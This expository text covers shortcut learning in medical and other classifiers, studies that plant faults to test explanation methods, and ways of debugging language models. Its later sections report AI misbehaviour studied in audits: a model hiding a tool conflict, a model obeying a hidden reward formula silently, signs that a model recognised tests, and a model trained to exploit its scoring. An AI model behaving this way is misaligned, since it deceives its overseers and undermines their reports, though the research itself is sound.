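DeGrave and colleagues began their COVID-19 investigation with the drop in performance at other hospitals. They used expected gradients to make heatmaps, which often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. To test whether these markers affected the prediction, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one.

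As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than swapping the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised its log-odds by 6.57. These edits involved only a few images, but they support what the heatmaps and the tests at other hospitals had suggested.

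DeGrave and colleagues recommended better data instead of a repair to the finished network. One common technique, training a network to ignore where an image came from, wouldn't work here because the source and the diagnosis always went together. A network that couldn't tell the sources apart couldn't have separated the diagnoses either. Performance still fell on outside images when the two collections used came from the same region of Spain.

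The certified detectives later found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of these three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. The findings are compatible because a dataset without those two shortcuts can still contain others.

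### Scanner fingerprints in 2026

Newer research has found the same kind of fault in photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound to measure blood and oxygen in tissue. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four scanners of the same model. Each left its own pattern in the images because of broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy.

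The researchers first tried to clean the images from two of the scanners by filling in data from broken sensors, reducing the noise and aligning the images by depth. The visible differences shrank, but a network could still identify the scanner perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Even with 3 by 3 millimetre patches of tissue, it reached 0.98 using all the wavelengths of light. Someone checking the cleaned images by eye might have concluded that the problem was gone.

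Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They set the correlation between scanner and diagnosis, which can run from −1 to 1. At 0.5, if the groups are equal in size, 75% of one scanner's patients are sick and 25% of the other's. The corresponding correlation for the hospital tag in the worked example is 0.9. A network trained at 0.5 was biased towards calling patients sick on one scanner and well on the other, and its AUC dropped sharply when the test data did not have the same link. As the link in training grew stronger, heatmaps shifted from the tissue to areas above the skin where scanner noise was most visible.

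Training on data without the link worked better than cleaning the images. The resulting network performed about equally well at every strength of the link in the test data, with no significant difference between the scanners. It could presumably still have identified the scanner, but doing so no longer helped it predict the disease. Because the researchers created the link themselves, the study doesn't show how often such links occur in practice. The fix requires knowing which scanner took each image and having enough sick and well patients from both scanners.

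## Checking whether an explanation method can reveal a fault

Heatmaps helped find the horse tag and the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, but in both cases the researchers also edited the images to confirm the fault. Before an engineer relies on an explanation method, she should know how often it reveals real faults and how often it raises false alarms about sound models. She can't learn this from a model whose faults are unknown, because she has nothing to check the explanation against. Researchers therefore deliberately introduce a fault into a model, then test whether the method reveals it and whether people using the method notice it.

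### Scrambling the parameters

The crudest way to damage a model is to replace its learned parameters with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to image networks one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. A method that explains the model should give a very different map once the parameters are random. In the two-weight X-ray model, for example, the gradients are the weights, so replacing the weights also replaces the explanation.

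Plain gradients changed as they should, and so did GradCAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradients, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes in a picture without using a model. A radiologist who sees a lung outlined in such a map may think the network relies on the lungs, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

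In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers scrambled several layers, but the signs of the attributions changed so much that their ranking no longer matched the original. Someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed the change in ranking.

In a second check, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

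Later work partly supports these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every tested method that did not modify the gradient calculation responded to scrambled parameters. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. Researchers still use the original check, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is weak evidence that a method can reveal a fault, since a map can depend on the parameters and still fail to show that the model relies on a hospital tag.

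### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted a spurious signal in a set of photographs by putting every bird against a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. They then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it backgrounds without animals, it chose the animal that had been paired with each background 97% of the time, so it had learned to rely on the spurious signal. Without this check, a heatmap that ignored the background could have been correct, because the network might not have been using the background.

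The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with two expected maps. The strict map assigned all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. The looser map weighted the strict one by the attributions that the method produced for the background alone. They measured similarity with an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. Scores against the looser map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they concluded that the methods could identify the spurious background.

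The methods did worse with the strict map. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two was VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image, and it had the highest score with the looser map. Because the looser map uses the method's own output, a high score may mostly mean that adding an animal hardly changed the heatmap.

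The heatmap methods were poor at revealing wrong training labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps would give an engineer little sign of the error. This is probably because a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the image. Influence functions looked more promising in a small trial of 50 examples, where the researchers had to check an average of 11% of the training set.

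The 2020 study also repeated the scrambling test. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse discovery, didn't respond to changes in the upper layers.

### How 54 testers judged the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether each model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image.

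Participants clearly rejected models with shuffled training labels, a scrambled top layer or unfamiliar breeds, but they mainly cited the models' wrong predictions, not the heatmaps, as their reason.

The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test, because its predictions were presumably mostly right on photographs with the same backgrounds. Most participants said its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. With gradients and SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3, and the faulty one had a slightly higher average (3.05 against 2.81). Some participants still recommended the faulty model.

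So people used the heatmaps when the predictions showed no sign of a fault, though not reliably. Because the study had no group that saw only predictions, it is hard to say how much the heatmaps contributed. The researchers add that people may behave differently on tasks they know less well than dog breeds.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers planted three signals, each in a separate model: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, the signal appeared on images of children before puberty. The researchers used the spurious score described earlier to confirm which models relied on a signal.

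The researchers then made three comparisons. To test whether a method could detect a known signal, they compared the faulty model's heatmap with a map that highlighted only the signal. To test for false alarms, they compared that same map with the heatmap of a sound model that ignored the signal. To test whether a method could reveal an unknown signal, they compared the two models' heatmaps on images without it, since similar heatmaps would give an engineer no warning. The table shows the results for the tag with two of the four attribution methods. The other two, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, gave results similar to those for gradients.

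| Task and method | Faulty model highlights the tag | Sound model highlights the tag | Similarity of the two models' maps without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees, gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

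The methods highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the sound models as for the faulty ones. For dogs, the gradients even matched the expected map better when the model was sound. An engineer who tested a method only on a faulty model would have counted the highlighting as a success.

With the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 in any task, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. An engineer who already suspected the blur would have got little confirmation from a heatmap.

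The evidence about unknown signals is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal them, but the methods other than guided backpropagation produced noticeably different maps for the faulty and sound models. That difference might only reflect ordinary variation between two trained networks, and an engineer usually has no sound version of the model to compare with.

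This measure also assumes that she sees only images without the signal. That may be realistic for rare signals, like the word "movie" in the film reviews. But in the worked X-ray example, half of the images have the hospital tag, so a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include some of them.

The study also tested TCAV, a concept activation method. Like the repair by Anders and colleagues, it starts from the direction in the network's activations that separates images with a concept, such as the tag, from other images. It then calculates whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class, such as "before puberty". TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes and seemed less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps, but it didn't detect reliance on blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, the results for faulty and sound models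 were statistically indistinguishable, so an engineer would have to think of the tag to detect reliance on it this way.

### Users with and without a warning

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed models for use. Only 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

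| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the faulty model. All three methods lowered its rating to 3, significantly below the 4 from people who saw only predictions. With influential training images, however, the sound model's rating was also 3, so participants may have just become more doubtful in general. With heatmaps and concept activation, the sound model rated one point higher than the faulty one, but the faulty model's rating of 3 would not stop its release.

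When people were warned, only concept activation led them to reject the faulty model. Those who were warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one, so the warning alone wasn't enough. Concept activation can score the suspected signal by name, which may be easier to act on than a highlighted area in an image.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

These studies used older networks and methods, but a recent experiment found the same problem with false alarms. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three sets of images. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the answer. The third had no watermarks.

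The first group of networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became uninformative, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%.

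Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how visually striking a feature is, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes. They mention the horse tag, and their experiment included the same method with the same settings. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also confirmed that fault by editing pictures, so their diagnosis stands, but the heatmap alone would have been weak evidence for it.

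Some of the apparent false alarms may be faithful explanations. A network that recognizes a dog in a watermarked image may have to detect the watermark to discount it. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had one, so the watermark probably affected their outputs. A highlighted feature can affect a model's output without being a shortcut, and the engineer has to edit the image to find out what effect the feature has.

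### Conflicting and manipulated explanations

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. For the patient with both a chest drain and a metal token, removing one signal at a time assigns no credit to either, while Shapley values assign half to each. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing a signal while the other remains, and the second averages a signal's effect over cases with and without the other.

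Explanation methods also disagree on real networks. With the strict map of the bird and dog backgrounds, integrated gradients scored 0.70 and VarGrad 0.075 on the same network, so their heatmaps must have differed considerably. An engineer who runs five methods and keeps the heatmap that fits her suspicion could find support for many wrong ideas. It's safer to choose the method before looking at the results.

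Tests of explanation methods also sometimes give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation failed the scrambling test in 2018 and passed a modified version in 2021. In the 2022 study, it was the best of the four methods at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

All of these experiments concern accidental faults, but people can also manipulate explanations deliberately. A dishonest vendor could build a model that detects LIME's partly blanked copies and behaves differently on them, so that the explanation hides the fault. A buyer who can't trust the vendor should run counterfactual tests on realistic inputs she chooses herself, because these would be harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use.

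### Confirming a suspicion and finding the unexpected

Explanation methods have had real successes, such as exposing the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays and the padding around the aeroplane pictures. Only grouped heatmaps revealed the padding, so these methods can sometimes uncover an unexpected fault.

It's hard to know how often this happens, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find and can't count the ones they miss. Tests with planted faults give a better idea of the error rates, and the results suggest using heatmaps to identify features that might be causing a fault. A false alarm wastes little time if the engineer edits out the highlighted feature and sees that the prediction doesn't change. A missed fault is more serious, because she may release the faulty model. Since heatmaps gave so little sign of the blur, a normal-looking heatmap is poor evidence that a model is sound.

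Several newer methods try to find faults that nobody has named in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) replaces one-by-one inspection of attribution maps with an automated audit that aims to find cues people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, developed a method that finds the parts of a sound recording that drive a classifier's output. It uses six models to describe those parts in words, then summarises the descriptions from 30 recordings of each class. It keeps a concept only if at least three of the six models support it.

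To test the method, the researchers trained five networks on recordings in which one sound accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Four networks learned to rely on the accompanying sound. The network for liquid sounds scored 0.85 when speech was present and 0.58 when it wasn't. The method correctly identified the accompanying sound for three of these four networks, but for the other it reported "continuous sound" instead of wind. The fifth network hadn't learned to associate dogs with clocks, and the method correctly did not report clocks. These results are good, but the test was small. The method also described some applause as an explosion, so a person still has to check its output.

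*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes a similar approach to text classifiers. A language model proposes suspicious patterns, such as the word "never", and writes a short piece of code to detect each one. The method then uses statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a particular label. A language model rewrites sentences to remove these patterns while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

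The tests covered two networks that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related network trained on the same data, so a pattern's presence in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Some of the confirmed patterns were already well known to researchers, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text describing them. Its success with these doesn't show that it would propose a new one.

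Even when a method shows a fault, people may not see it as a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation for each decision was five images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Five images with the same background suggested that the AI relied on the background, which was irrelevant.

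An instruction video warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign. But they rated the AI 55.0 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which similar explanations did help people find biases, but those mostly involved isolated features such as watermarks, which are easier to spot.

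### A protocol for testing a method

A hospital that wants to use an explanation method on its X-ray network could test it as follows:

1. Plant a fault that could occur in real data. For example, add a small tag to 90% of the sick patients' training images and 10% of the others, and train a second network with faint scanner noise instead. The fault shouldn't be obvious from the images alone. Idahl and colleagues criticise an earlier test that inserted the words "text" and "video" into sentences, because the odd grammar gave the fault away. It also helps to vary the share of images with the signal, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does with a coloured patch, to learn how strong a shortcut has to be before the method reveals it.
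2. Train a comparison network on images where the signal is equally common among sick and well patients. Use the spurious score to check that the faulty network relies on the signal and the comparison network doesn't.
3. Run the method on both networks with the same randomly chosen images. Idahl and colleagues warn that showing people only the images with the fault makes a method look more useful than it is, since nobody would know which images to choose in practice.
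4. Ask the engineers who will use the method to judge both networks, without telling them about the planted fault. Give one group only the predictions, another the explanations, and a third an irrelevant map, such as the output of an edge detector. In a study described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an uninformative map made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, so the third group shows whether the explanation does more than add a picture.
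5. Reject the method if its maps hardly change when the parameters are scrambled, or if it highlights the signal about as strongly in the sound network as in the faulty one. Also reject it if the engineers who see explanations are no better at telling the two networks apart than those who see only predictions.

Suppose 30 of 40 engineers reject the faulty network after seeing the explanations. If 28 of the 40 also reject the sound network, the explanations have mostly made them suspicious of both networks. If only 6 reject the sound network, and the group that sees only predictions can't tell the two apart, the hospital has good evidence that the method helps with faults like the tag. It would still need separate results for the scanner noise, since a method that reveals a visible tag may miss a signal spread across the whole image.

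## Finding why a language model misbehaves

An engineer can compare the one number an X-ray network gives for each image with a diagnosis. A language model writes text, and many different texts can be acceptable answers to the same request, so she has to define what a failure is before she can count failures. The text also changes from run to run, because the computer draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities the model supplies. She therefore has to measure how often a fault occurs, since she can learn little from one bad response.

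Language models also go through several stages of training, and odd behaviour can come from any of them. Engineers first train a model to predict a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Unlike an X-ray network, a language model can also write an explanation of its own behaviour, but the engineer has to decide how much to trust that explanation.

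Sometimes the measurement is at fault. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) tested several models on questions about retrieved documents and found that the models failed on the same part of the benchmark. The team checked the reference answers, dropped unreliable metrics and brought its automated judge into closer agreement with human experts. One model's correctness score then rose from 0.74 to 0.90, although the team had fixed only the test.

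Once the engineer trusts the measurement, she can look for the cause in the prompt, the model's written reasoning, its activations and its training data.

### Editing the prompt and sampling again

The counterfactual test from the X-ray examples also works on text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made when explaining an animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

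When the researchers then renamed the two parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the mistake, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. The model apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues found this case with an automated procedure. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for measuring it. An agent then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and compares how often the behaviour occurs, and a judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. In another case, a request for a lighthearted comedy produced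 a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

A rate measured from 30 responses is still noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 from the same prompt has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. For their later tests, Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. They excluded edits that fell in between.

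Some behaviours change for no apparent reason. A small rewording can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna, and an engineer learns nothing useful from that. An edit to a long prompt may also change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured rates, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably partly wrong.

Even a clean experiment only identifies what in the prompt triggers the fault. It doesn't show where the model learned to rely on parameter names, which someone at Google would need to know to correct the training data. The engineer also needs an idea of what to edit.

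### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is the easiest way to get ideas about what causes a fault, but the text may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes when they remove the hint, the hint influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Researchers can also train models to mention the influence of hints, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hase and Potts that suggests this training carries over poorly to other questions. Hase and Potts's method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and 2 points on ordinary benchmark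 questions. A model that does well on the hint test may therefore still leave out the causes of its everyday mistakes.

Auditors at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found several such omissions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the tool had been rigged to return 492. Although its instructions told it to report results accurately, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which would have given a user the right answer but a false impression of where it came from.

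In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Comparing responses to the two prompts reveals the formula's influence, but reading a single response would not. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

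These set-ups are artificial, but Karvonen and colleagues also ran their procedure on reasoning models with ordinary prompts. They found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought, including some cases of unfaithful reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a language model has better evidence about itself than an outsider does. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Each model trained on experiments about itself and, separately, on experiments about the other, and it predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. Earlier studies disagree on whether models have this privileged access.

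Training on such experiments made Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model better at predicting the effect of a given edit, and they came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same edits from the transcript. Training them to write open explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the outcomes but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A model's account of itself is best treated as a suggestion that an engineer can test by editing the prompt.

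### Turning activations into text

If the cause is missing from the written reasoning, it may still be present in the activations. One approach is to adapt the attribution methods used on images. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag. They took the token where a response first went wrong and a better alternative, then divided the difference between the model's scores for the two among the input tokens:

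Δ = score(wrong token) − score(better token)

This answers the question of why the model wrote one token rather than another. But Tan and colleagues accepted only pairs in which swapping in the better token corrected the response. They found such a pair for 41% of failures on mathematics problems and 17% on long tasks with tools. Even then, the attributions were only sometimes informative. All the failures came from small models, with four billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models may fail differently.

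A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a few features from a large learned list. Someone then has to label the features and work out what a combination of labels means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, which skips this step by describing the activation in plain English.

It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training tries to make this loss small:

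L = average of ‖ h − R(V(h)) ‖²

This is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖ h − h̄ ‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and that the rebuilt ones miss by 0.15. The fraction explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

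The verbaliser can't do this at first, because a language model has never been given one of its own activations in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be using to predict the next token. They then trained the verbaliser to write these guesses and the reconstructor to turn them back into activations. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the original activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80% by rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor recover the activations, while the reconstructor continued to train.

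The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. Some early runs without the initial guesses produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. This made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the usable information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

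They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to refer to a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy.

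### The Russian replies of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this during the pre-release audit by running the autoencoder on the affected conversations and reading its descriptions at successive tokens.

In one conversation, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was not a native English speaker and that their first language was really Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, which might have been the cue, but references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

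They then examined five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This comparison mattered because the verbaliser often invents details. If it had mentioned foreign languages at random, it would have named the wrong ones as well.

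The signal was so persistent, and began so early, that the researchers suspected the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated non-English prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could lower its loss by guessing the original language from subtle cues in the English, perhaps an unusual phrase. It would then make the same kind of guess about people who had written in English from the start. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description.

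Much of the evidence for this diagnosis came from outside the autoencoder. The champagne test was an edit to the prompt, and anyone could have found the malformed pairs by searching the data. But the researchers knew what to search for because they had got the idea from the autoencoder that the model was guessing the user's native language. Retraining without the malformed pairs would be the most direct test of whether they caused the problem.

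### Errors in the descriptions

The descriptions that mentioned the rabbit also quoted phrases that weren't in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. An automated judge found that the text supported about 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details.

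Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these are more often true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder's descriptions are true. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older open model, researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and started another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made implausible. After reinforcement learning, the normal autoencoder explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%. A judge found 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

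The descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token of the text, and even implausible descriptions tended to get that token right. This may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction, whatever the other paragraphs contain. An autoencoder trained only on final paragraphs explained 67%. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had far more plausible claims than either Qwen version but a lower reconstruction score, about 0.61. The small model's percentages therefore don't apply to Claude, but the warning about the reconstruction score does.

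An engineer can check claims about the text by reading it, but she has no such way to check claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, these signs appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. If the autoencoders' descriptions are right, Claude's written reasoning omitted something that could affect its behaviour.

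Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test this indirectly. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations when they rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, and it rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test". The measure therefore seems to track something real, but the percentages themselves mean little. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and missed the relevant passages.

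Sampling was used because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to read a conversation of more than about ten thousand tokens in full. An autoencoder trained on one layer can also miss information found in another.

### Three activation tools and no gain

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation tools help someone predict how a model will respond to changed inputs, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the natural language autoencoder, so the test didn't come from opponents of the method.

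The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming max and min to a and b, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In the basic version, it saw only the conversation. In the others, it could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations).

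None of the tools helped the predictor. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, they changed its AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but this produced no gain.

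The predictor did use what the tools gave it. Sometimes they revealed helpful information, such as a memorised association, but in other cases they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language descriptions stated a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time.

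The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a secret and an investigator tries to uncover it. In one game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit the scoring system used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without one.

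Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a planted secret stands out in the activations as unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is usually already in the prompt, as the parameter names were, so a tool that reports its presence adds no new information.

The researchers acknowledge that the test has limits. They could not let the predictor edit prompts or activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit. In every case in the test, an engineer could have run the edit instead of predicting its result. Activation tools would be most valuable where she can't, for example when she wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The researchers consider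 their result a bad sign for such cases, but not proof that the tools fail there.

They also questioned whether the published successes of natural language autoencoders had required the method. They wrote short descriptions of four behaviours from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, without the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses of each cause. Both models' training data ended before the paper appeared. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three guesses in ten attempts.

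| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to English prompts | Translated prompts paired with untranslated responses | 10 | 6 |
| Ignores a wrong result from a tool | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Finishes a rhyming couplet | The model had a rhyme ready at the end of the first line | 8 | 10 |
| Keeps giving a wrong answer after reasoning correctly | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 | 10 |

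The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included helpful details. A guess also needs confirming, but for the Russian replies that would have meant searching the fine-tuning data for English prompts with foreign-language responses, which is much less work than training an autoencoder. It makes sense to ask a capable model for likely causes first, and to examine the activations if none of them is confirmed.

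### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

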